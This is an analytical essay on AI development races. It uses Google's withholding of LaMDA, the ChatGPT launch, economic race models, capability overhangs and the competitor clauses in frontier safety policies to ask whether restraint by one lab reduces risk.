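Gan models the speed of development, but Google withheld a product and kept training models. In Gan's model, a lab that withholds a product without slowing its research arrives on the same date and adds the same hazard, so its rivals have no reason to change their pace. The lab might even speed up, because racing labs use 45% of their compute to serve customers, and a lab without customers could move some of that into research.

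The comparison of private gain with shared harm does apply here. A company that releases a chatbot early keeps the whole advantage of being early, while much of the harm falls on other people. But companies can differ in how much of that harm they take into account. Google had a trusted search engine to protect, so it may have borne more of the harm from a bad chatbot than a young company would have. That would have made waiting easier to justify for Google than for OpenAI.

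In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if every lab published its findings about capability immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them forward, including toward the hazard. Google's papers on Meena and LaMDA fell well short of this, since they came out after the work was done and OpenAI had no obligation to publish its own findings in return.

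More productive safety research would lead racing labs to speed up, which would offset part of its benefit. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, bringing the probability back up to 66%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

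### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms that watch and respond to each other, each choosing a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds this safety threshold. If one does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood never falls as the leading firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

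The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which the two economists summarise in one number, the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never stops. Between these values, permanent restraint and unlimited racing are both possible, and each firm does best by matching the other.

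One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm slightly in the lead can stay at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then holds back as well, both are safe from then on and the leader was right to wait. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small loss, about 1.5%, is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, similarly finds that when the danger is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will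 give up first.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a delay *L*, when the firm deploys its model. A firm that secretly races during that time gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone can respond. With *g* = ½ and a delay of six months, that lead equals three months of progress at top speed. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain restraint only if *L* is below a certain limit. They can sustain it with any delay when the danger is very high, but when the danger is low they can't sustain it even without a delay.

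This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in how teams can use that information. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing a rival's strength only helps it judge how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Real AI developers release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. The 2013 model may describe a final sprint, when no developer expects another turn.

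Rivals can't fully see what a developer has built but not released, so a company that has slowed its research looks to them much like one that is racing in private. Google's papers gave competitors some idea of how far it had got with LaMDA. If a developer withholds its papers as well as its products, rivals have less evidence that it is being cautious, and so less reason to be cautious themselves.

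### Whether racing is rational

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Two actors can each race towards it or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, yet both do better if neither races than if both do.

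Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the 4 for racing alone is too high. Racing raises the chance of catastrophes that would also hurt the winner, such as losing control of the AI or provoking an enemy to attack before the AI is finished. And the winner may not come to dominate everyone else. If this brings the value of racing alone below 3, the best answer to a rival that holds back is to hold back too. They concede that racing can still be the best answer to a rival that is certain to race, but reply that nobody can be that certain and that one side can influence the other through cooperation or deterrence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung apply the argument to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve safety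 both on its own and with others.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose a disaster would inflict the same loss *D* on every competitor and is equally likely whoever deploys first. The expected loss from disaster is then the same for the winner and the loser, so it cancels out when a competitor compares winning with losing, and only the prize is left. Tan calls the resulting conditions a "suicide region", in which competitors deploy even though they expect a net loss. A larger *D* widens this region. On this account, even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow anyone down.

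These conclusions depend on strong assumptions. In Tan's race, the winner takes nearly everything and the rival is already racing, so holding back doesn't prevent the disaster. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which competitors can still decide whether to start. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded from a race model that incentives will keep favouring speed until competitors can coordinate using common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each knows the risks and knows that the others know them.

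Much of this disagreement depends on whether a developer can make a disaster less likely by holding back alone. In Tan's race it can't, but in Gan's model, one of the three labs can remove up to a third of the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates danger, so restraint by the leader lowers the risk until a rival catches up, and restraint by a firm that is behind has no effect on it. If they are right, a developer can do the most to reduce the risk while it is ahead, which is also when it has the most to lose by waiting.

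None of this gave Google's competitors much reason to hold back their chatbots in 2022. An offensive chatbot from one company would not have destroyed its rivals' businesses and might have brought them customers. The argument that racing harms even the winner applies only to systems that could cause a catastrophe, and it gives a company reason to slow down only if the company believes it.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

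People may respond differently from the profit-maximising firms in a model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants play a race online for money. They analysed 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points.

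At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it did not. The result in the paper's title is weaker evidence because it comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions.

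In that analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the strongest pattern was players copying their opponents. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

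Each player's setback hurt only that player, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would hold back to avoid a shared disaster. It also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play was caused by competition. It does suggest that people copy caution as well as recklessness, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose it. They could copy it because the screen showed them their opponent's last move in every round.

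## Whether the delay stored up capability and sharpened the race

Google's chatbots kept improving while the company withheld them, and most people could not tell how good they had become. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith warns that restraint can build up "overhangs", stored progress that harms a civilisation that hasn't had the chance to adapt to it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, still thinks developers should be able to slow down when safety requires it. If Google built up an overhang, its caution may have made the 2023 race more sudden than steady releases would have.

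A capability overhang is a gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people have available or in use, and it can close suddenly. Writers on AI use "overhang" for at least three kinds of gap, and Google's restraint could not have created all of them.

### Latent abilities, withheld systems and spare computing power

A model may have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. A little fine-tuning can then improve its behaviour quickly, because the developer has already done the expensive part of the training. Google's brief fine-tuning brought out such abilities in LaMDA.

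A developer may also have a working system that it keeps from the public, as Google did with LaMDA.

"Overhang" can also refer to spare computing power. If a developer stops training larger models for a few years while chips get better and cheaper, it could train a much larger one straight away when it resumes. Zach Stein-Perlman mainly uses the word this way in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He would measure overhang by how many times more computation leading developers could put into training if they wanted to and were allowed to.

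Google plainly had a system it was withholding. Its restraint may also have left some of the system's abilities undiscovered, since a few testers with a restricted app will find fewer uses for a chatbot than the public will. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), OpenAI recalls being "shocked" by how quickly people adopted ChatGPT and by the creative uses they found for it. But Google's restraint created little spare computing power, because the company never stopped training. If anything, computing power limited the size of the model behind Bard.

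### The case that Google made the race sharper

The argument is that the delay made a race that might have built up over years start close to full speed. Chatbots improved a great deal between January 2020 and November 2022, mostly out of public view. ChatGPT then revealed the improvement to users, investors and governments within the same few weeks, so none of them had time to adjust. Google could respond within months because it already had LaMDA.

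Some evidence points to hidden progress. In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* reported that many observers believed Google and Meta had internal tools at least as good as ChatGPT and were withholding them for fear of causing offence or being sued. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, called ChatGPT "nothing revolutionary" and said other companies had matched it. But LeCun worked for a competitor, and outsiders could not test the withheld systems against ChatGPT.

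Much of the progress was also public. Google had published its papers, and OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 without a waiting list for a year. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argued in the comments on his January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had such an effect because people's perceptions of language models had fallen far behind reality. He expected that gap to close eventually anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. On this view, the overhang was largely a gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do, and Google's withholding was only one cause of it.

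OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) says that ChatGPT grew from 1 million users in 2022 to more than 800 million weekly users by January 2026, and calls it the fastest-adopted technology in history. Later, better models account for much of the 800 million. The 1 million is better evidence of a shock, since ChatGPT was public for only the last month of 2022. It shows that people wanted a chatbot, but not that anyone had been holding one back. The response surprised OpenAI too, which suggests that knowing what a model can do is a poor guide to how the public will receive it. Investors and governments might have been surprised even if Google had given them a full demonstration of LaMDA.

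Nobody can observe how much money would have gone into AI without ChatGPT. One critic of Christiano estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, which makes the increase 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that range. He estimated that if OpenAI had skipped the launch, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of this money would go directly towards AGI and partly because there was a small chance that the launch had changed the race enormously. Another commenter thought the investment total was inflated and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a large increase.

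People made these guesses early in 2023 while arguing about a different question, whether research on RLHF had done harm. The largest is under four months, while Google's withholding delayed public access to a chatbot by up to about a year and a half. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone worried about AGI might gladly trade a year without a chatbot for a few more weeks to prepare.

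Prominent releases didn't obviously become more frequent either. In the four months before ChatGPT's launch, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, a model for scientific research, and Character.AI opened its service. In the four months after it, Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened Bard. This is a short list of well-known launches, not a full count. The mix of companies releasing chatbots did change, since Microsoft and Google, two of the world's largest technology companies, were now putting them beside their search engines.

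The effect on governments could have gone either way. Axios described the United States as still almost entirely making voluntary recommendations. Christiano's critic feared that regulation would be much harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft "doubling down on AI". Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. The same commenter added that a run of startling AI products might make ordinary people want regulation, and a shock can indeed draw attention to a problem when years of gradual change would not.

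The evidence is strongest on Google's speed. Google announced Bard only 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. The first stage of LaMDA's training alone had taken about two months, so Google could hardly have built a chatbot from nothing between December and March. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, Blake Lemoine told TheWrap that if a rival product became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". Yet Microsoft responded even faster without a stored chatbot of its own, by using OpenAI's technology, so a partnership can also let a company enter a race quickly.

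The delay may also have added a competitor. Mustafa Suleyman, who had wanted to ship LaMDA, left Google and co-founded Inflection AI. According to ITPro, he says it raised "a billion and a half dollars" and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips.

The main weakness in the argument is that OpenAI's chatbot, not Google's, surprised people, although Google's withholding may have kept public expectations low. When Google released Bard, people had already been using ChatGPT for nearly four months, so Bard added little to what they could do. Google's stored capability probably mattered more to the competition between the two companies than to the shock that started it.

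### What an earlier Google launch might have done

If Google had opened LaMDA to the public in May 2021 instead of showing it on stage, people would have met a weaker chatbot first and had more time to get used to the technology. But the same race might have started 18 months sooner, when developers knew less about making chatbots safe. Google did not publish the results of LaMDA's safety training until January 2022. An even earlier launch would have meant releasing Meena, whose published score did not measure whether its answers were true or harmful.

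An earlier launch might also not have started a race. Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, released BlenderBot 3 as a free chatbot, and no rush followed. Axios reports that Meta withdrew its Galactica demonstration after three days because scholars complained fiercely that it produced unreliable information. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, it could have failed too, and that might have made companies more cautious, as Tay's failure did in 2016.

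If so, ChatGPT had something that the earlier systems lacked. Christiano's critic thought it was RLHF, which he or she called "approximately the only difference from GPT-3". Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect by training the newer model on examples of good conversation. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were much weaker.

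The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose aggressive replies seemed to show what happens when a company uses the next best method instead of RLHF. This is good evidence for the importance of RLHF only if an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot is correct.

OpenAI also made ChatGPT free and easy to use. Neither a free chat page (BlenderBot 3) nor a strong model that mainly software developers could use (GPT-3) seems to have been enough on its own. ChatGPT combined a better model with easy public access. Google could have opened LaMDA to the public in 2021, but it is uncertain whether the model was good enough. If Pichai is right that it still needed more RLHF, Google had less capability ready to release than the story of a stored-up ChatGPT implies, and much of the surprise came from OpenAI's own work.

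A race in image generation also started without any influence from Google's chatbots. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with built-in safeguards, and then a smaller rival, Stable Diffusion, drew attention away from it by offering a similar service with far fewer limits. A race in text generation would probably have started before long too, whatever Google did with LaMDA.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

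OpenAI explained why it releases systems early in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in the months after ChatGPT. It expects powerful AI to greatly speed up progress, and thinks people will adjust better gradually than all at once. Using weak systems first would let them find out what goes wrong, adapt the economy and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low". The company adds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so a developer can't plan for all this in private. It has to release a system, learn from what happens and correct its mistakes, so that it never has just one chance to get things right.

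By this argument, Google should have made LaMDA public in 2021. Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts post partly supports this. A developer that stops releasing systems but continues to train them still learns how to make more powerful ones, while society loses most of its chance to prepare, because preparing seems to require widespread use. Safety research suffers less if the developer shares its models with outside researchers, but Google refused when its own staff asked it to do so.

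OpenAI qualified its argument by saying that the balance could shift if releases began to cause too much harm, and gave "accelerating an unsafe race" as one example. But a company in a race is badly placed to judge when this has happened.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that the argument doesn't support what OpenAI was doing. A developer that wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and it planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these, and that OpenAI was gradual only in that it wasn't doing years of research in secret and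 then releasing everything at once.

Alexander guessed at the longer arguments that might lie behind OpenAI's position. One is that a careful developer should race ahead now and use up its lead later, when safety researchers can study truly dangerous systems. Another is that an early scare, such as an AI killing a few people, would leave the world more time to respond than a late one. A third is that holding back leaves easy improvements that a future AI might find on its own, becoming far more capable before anyone notices. If researchers find those improvements now, later progress will depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly.

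He doubted all three arguments. OpenAI had led in language models for only a few months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models. The safety researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing systems. And each argument depends on companies and governments behaving well later, when the temptations will be greater. He also thought that each advance left less time before superintelligence. On the forecasting site Metaculus, its expected date had moved from about 2043 to 2031, although he suspected that forecasters had overreacted.

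Alexander's reply seems right about the pace, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's objection to Google's approach. His preferred schedule also begins with a release. If Google had followed it, the company would have released LaMDA and then waited, and neither Google nor OpenAI tried anything like that.

OpenAI's argument also suits its business, a point The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* makes about a later version of the argument. By 2026 the company had put more weight on slowing down. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an international organisation that could help the world to slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", though he believed that broader interventions were required. Withholding scaling would build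 up spare computing power if OpenAI kept adding chips in the meantime. Google's restraint did not have this effect.

### Whether technologies catch up after a pause

People who oppose slowing AI often say that progress would only come faster afterwards. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists this among the objections she had heard, with the argument that fast work now makes later progress smoother and that smoothness matters more than time. She thinks many of these objections are at least somewhat wrong. She suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as overwhelming, so they count a delay that can't last for ever as no delay at all.

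Grace also doubts that valuable technologies always break through quickly. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. This overhang lasted 11 years without anyone holding penicillin back.

Stein-Perlman's post compares two simple models, one in which a developer that pauses eventually catches up to where it would have been, and one in which it resumes at its old rate and stays behind. He expects the truth to lie between them. If a pause lasts *T* months and the developer afterwards recovers a fraction *f* of the lost ground in a burst, the burst is worth *fT* months of normal progress and the lasting delay is (1 − *f*)*T* months. For example, with a 12-month pause and *f* = 0.25, the burst is worth three months and the lasting delay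 is nine.

The same fraction determines how much of its lead a developer keeps if it pauses. A leading developer loses little ground when *f* is high, but the world then gets a sudden jump in capability. If *f* is low, there is hardly any jump, but the developer uses up its lead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to expect *f* to be well below 1. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. More capable AI also brings in revenue, investors, talented staff and data about how people use chatbots, and it may speed up research directly. A developer that pauses loses some of these benefits.

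Google didn't pause development, but it lost some progress as well. It had no large public audience to learn from, and two of its best chatbot researchers left, so its withheld system was probably less advanced than it would have been after two years of public use. Still, a withheld system already exists, so its developer has no catching up to do. When the developer releases it, the public gets the whole improvement at once, unless a rival has already supplied an equivalent.

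There are few historical examples of a technology advancing in a burst after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through 135 entries in a database of costs and production and 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. A match required a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because components had improved.

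Land speed records came closest to catching up after a delay. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and progress remained slow until a jet-powered car took the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years before stalling again, but did not quite reach the pre-war trend.

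Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause came from technical difficulties, because the next generation of cable needed three changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that a stored-up fall in the cost of alcohol had suddenly reached them. The discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* on the forum LessWrong added one doubtful case, the US Navy between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

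The study concludes that AI progress after a ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all. It suggests three reasons. Governments rarely lift temporary restrictions completely. A ban dispels hype, so money and talented people go elsewhere. And AI developers buy so many of the most advanced chips that chips would improve more slowly without those purchases.

None of these reasons applies well to a company that withholds its own product. No law bound Google, so its managers could reverse course within weeks. ChatGPT increased the hype instead of dispelling it. Demand for chips didn't fall, because Google and its rivals kept training models. The study is good evidence against a burst after a general ban, but much weaker evidence about what happens when one developer holds back while the others carry on.

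A reader of the study raised a related objection on the AI Impacts blog. Many technologies stall when research on them stops, but AI may depend mainly on computing power, which gets cheaper regardless of any pause. The study's point about chip demand partly addresses this objection for a worldwide ban, but hardly does so for a pause by one developer, because its rivals would keep paying for better chips.

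### How the term is used in 2026

By early 2026 OpenAI was using "capability overhang" to mean something else, the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, had heard the idea repeatedly at Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, told a conference that closing this gap was "the biggest story in AI in 2026", according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026).

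OpenAI tried to measure the gap among people who pay for the same ChatGPT subscription. It counted the text its models generate while reasoning, as a sign of how demanding a user's questions were. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning text as the median user. Even among active users at companies with enterprise accounts, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

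OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy. It measures how much people use a product, and someone who only wants a recipe isn't missing out by using it only a little. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suspects that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear everyday need. Talk of a gap also makes greater use of OpenAI's products the natural remedy.

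The idea that use lags behind ability has independent support, though. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports hearing from executives that a few small teams in almost every company had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the rest of the organisation struggled to keep up.

This gap opens after a release, whereas Google's existed because there had been no release. The two gaps have different remedies, and a developer can close one while the other grows. Still, OpenAI's figures cast doubt on the idea that an earlier LaMDA launch would have kept the public up to date, because many paying users had not tried some of ChatGPT's main features more than three years after its launch.

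### What would tell the two accounts apart

The most direct test would be a blind comparison between the first public version of ChatGPT and the versions of LaMDA that Google had in May 2021 and November 2022. If people liked the 2021 version about as much as ChatGPT, Google had withheld a comparable chatbot. If they preferred ChatGPT to both versions by a wide margin, the surprise at its release owed more to OpenAI's work than to Google's delay. Google could run this test if it has kept the old models.

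Google's records from the 111 days before Bard opened would also help. If staff spent those days mainly on testing and on preparing to serve large numbers of users, Google had been holding a finished system. If they spent them on new training to make LaMDA usable, the stored system explains less of Google's speed.

Another clue would be the AI budgets for 2023 that Google, Microsoft and Meta had approved before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Steep increases in those budgets would suggest that the race was coming anyway, and that neither Google's delay nor the launch changed its pace much. If the budgets were flat and the companies abandoned them in December, that would suggest the launch sped up the race. It would not show that Google's delay was the cause, because a free ChatGPT might have had the same effect on companies with no unreleased chatbots.

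Separating those possibilities would require comparing many launches. If withholding sharpens races, rivals should respond faster and spend more after the launch of a long-withheld system than after the launch of an equally capable one that is the latest in a steady series. If they respond the same way to both, their response depends on how good the new system is and how easily people can use it.

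## Why restraint gives way when a rival ships

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google's investors and employees could not point to revenue or users the company had lost by keeping LaMDA from the public. ChatGPT made those losses visible and also made Google's caution less useful, because people who couldn't talk to LaMDA could now talk to a rival's chatbot with much the same faults.

A rough inequality separates these effects. Let *H* be the harm that a product would do to the public and *q* the fraction of that harm that withholding prevents. Let *R* be the damage to its own reputation that the company avoids by waiting, and *C* what it loses by waiting. A company that takes public harm as seriously as its own losses will withhold the product as long as

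*qH* + *R* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is 10 and *R* is 4. With no rival product, *q* is 1 and *C* might be 3. The left side is 14, which is more than 3, so the company waits. After a rival's launch, *q* might fall to 0.2 and *C* might rise to 8. The left side is now 6, which is less than 8, so the company releases the product even though it thinks the product is just as harmful as before. A rival's launch may also lower *R*, since people who have seen one chatbot make mistakes will expect them from the next.

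The benefits of waiting are also harder to see than the drawbacks, because a company can read a competitor's user numbers in the newspaper, but nobody can count the people a withheld chatbot would have misled.

The first company to ship is likely to be one with little to lose. In January 2023, Axios noted that start-ups had much less money and reputation at risk than Google or Meta, and predicted that the two companies' restraint could erode as they tried to show they hadn't fallen behind. It linked this to the "innovator's dilemma", Clayton Christensen's idea that successful companies protect their existing business and so leave an opening for newcomers. If that is right, a large company will hold back only until a more willing competitor has a product ready to release.

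### Google's faster reviews

Google changed how it reviewed AI products within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. *Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Grant, 2023), a *New York Times* article republished by the Deccan Herald, describes the change based on an internal slide presentation. Less than two weeks after the launch, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Jeff Dean and chief legal officer Kent Walker, met to discuss the company's AI plans. Google now planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

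Google set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" initiative, which pushed the employees who try to ensure that its technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. The company also planned to let the teams developing AI conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. Recalibrating openly changes the standard, but faster reviews and self-review can lower it too, because reviewers with less time find fewer faults and a team that wants to launch a product judges it leniently.

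Google kept its strictest standard for search, where mistakes could do the most damage to its main business. Its priorities for the search demonstration were to get facts right, ensure safety and get rid of misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words.

The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, all of which could bring Google lawsuits or fines. That fits the view that Google's caution was partly commercial, although slides about product plans may not list everything that worried the company. A Google spokesperson told Grant that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

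Google had little evidence that its safeguards had caught up. In its own analysis, its tools for detecting hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content did worse in every category than OpenAI reported for its tools, and worse than people. In the inequality, *H* had not fallen, but *q* and *C* had changed in favor of release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". Because OpenAI had shipped first, it was easy for him to promise that the company would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking with new models" as they became more powerful.

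### What haste cost Google

Investors also punished Google for a mistake it made while hurrying. In February 2023 it published a video in which Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong. Mollman (2023) reports in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that Alphabet's share price fell sharply.

The fall in Alphabet's share price gave Google a reason to take more care if investors disliked a careless demonstration, but a reason to speed up if they took the error as a sign that Google was behind Microsoft.

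Google's employees also complained about both delay and haste. In December, they had asked whether Google had missed its chance. At a company meeting on 2 March, one called the demonstration "demoralizing", and another wrote that launching AI seemed "like a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". A third asked why search, which is about finding true information, should be the first big use for a model that is not good at facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, replied that "Bard is not search", but conceded that Google couldn't stop people from using it for search. Google opened Bard to the public 19 days later, despite the complaints about haste.

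### What Google's leaders have said since

At the end of March 2023, Pichai told *The New York Times* that people would see Google "be bold and ship things", Fortune (2023) reported, but he added that it would do so responsibly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had sounded more worried in an interview that *Time* published in January, the same month as the news that DeepMind's parent company planned to accept more risk. He said that AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he urged competitors to be more careful. He compared some of them to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

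Google's leaders have since expressed different views of the delay. Sergey Brin, one of the two founders Pichai had called in, said in 2025 that Google had been too afraid to offer people a chatbot that might say foolish things. Hassabis said the same year that he would have preferred to keep the technology in the laboratory for longer. In 2026 Pichai defended the delay on the grounds that the chatbot was not ready.

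Brin was speaking after ChatGPT had succeeded. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021 and suffered a scandal like Tay's, he might now regret the release. Hassabis's wish depended on other companies holding back too, because Google could have kept LaMDA in the laboratory for years without stopping OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Google had no written rule to break in 2022, but large developers have since published policies on the most severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve of these policies. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without them.

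OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit one. It covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

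The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
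- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This departs from Altman's 2023 promise. Under the clause, OpenAI could respond to a rival by releasing a more powerful model with weaker safeguards than it had planned, though it could argue that the clause does not let it raise the overall risk.

A developer may struggle to confirm what a rival has done. OpenAI has said it chose to pause some training in 2026 without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays TechCrunch. If OpenAI can't tell whether a rival has weaker safeguards, it can't honestly use the clause.

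Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models from other companies and the safeguards on them. The framework does not specifically require OpenAI to tell the public about this step. A careless rival could therefore make a given set of safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause.

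The group also only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board provides oversight. A critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

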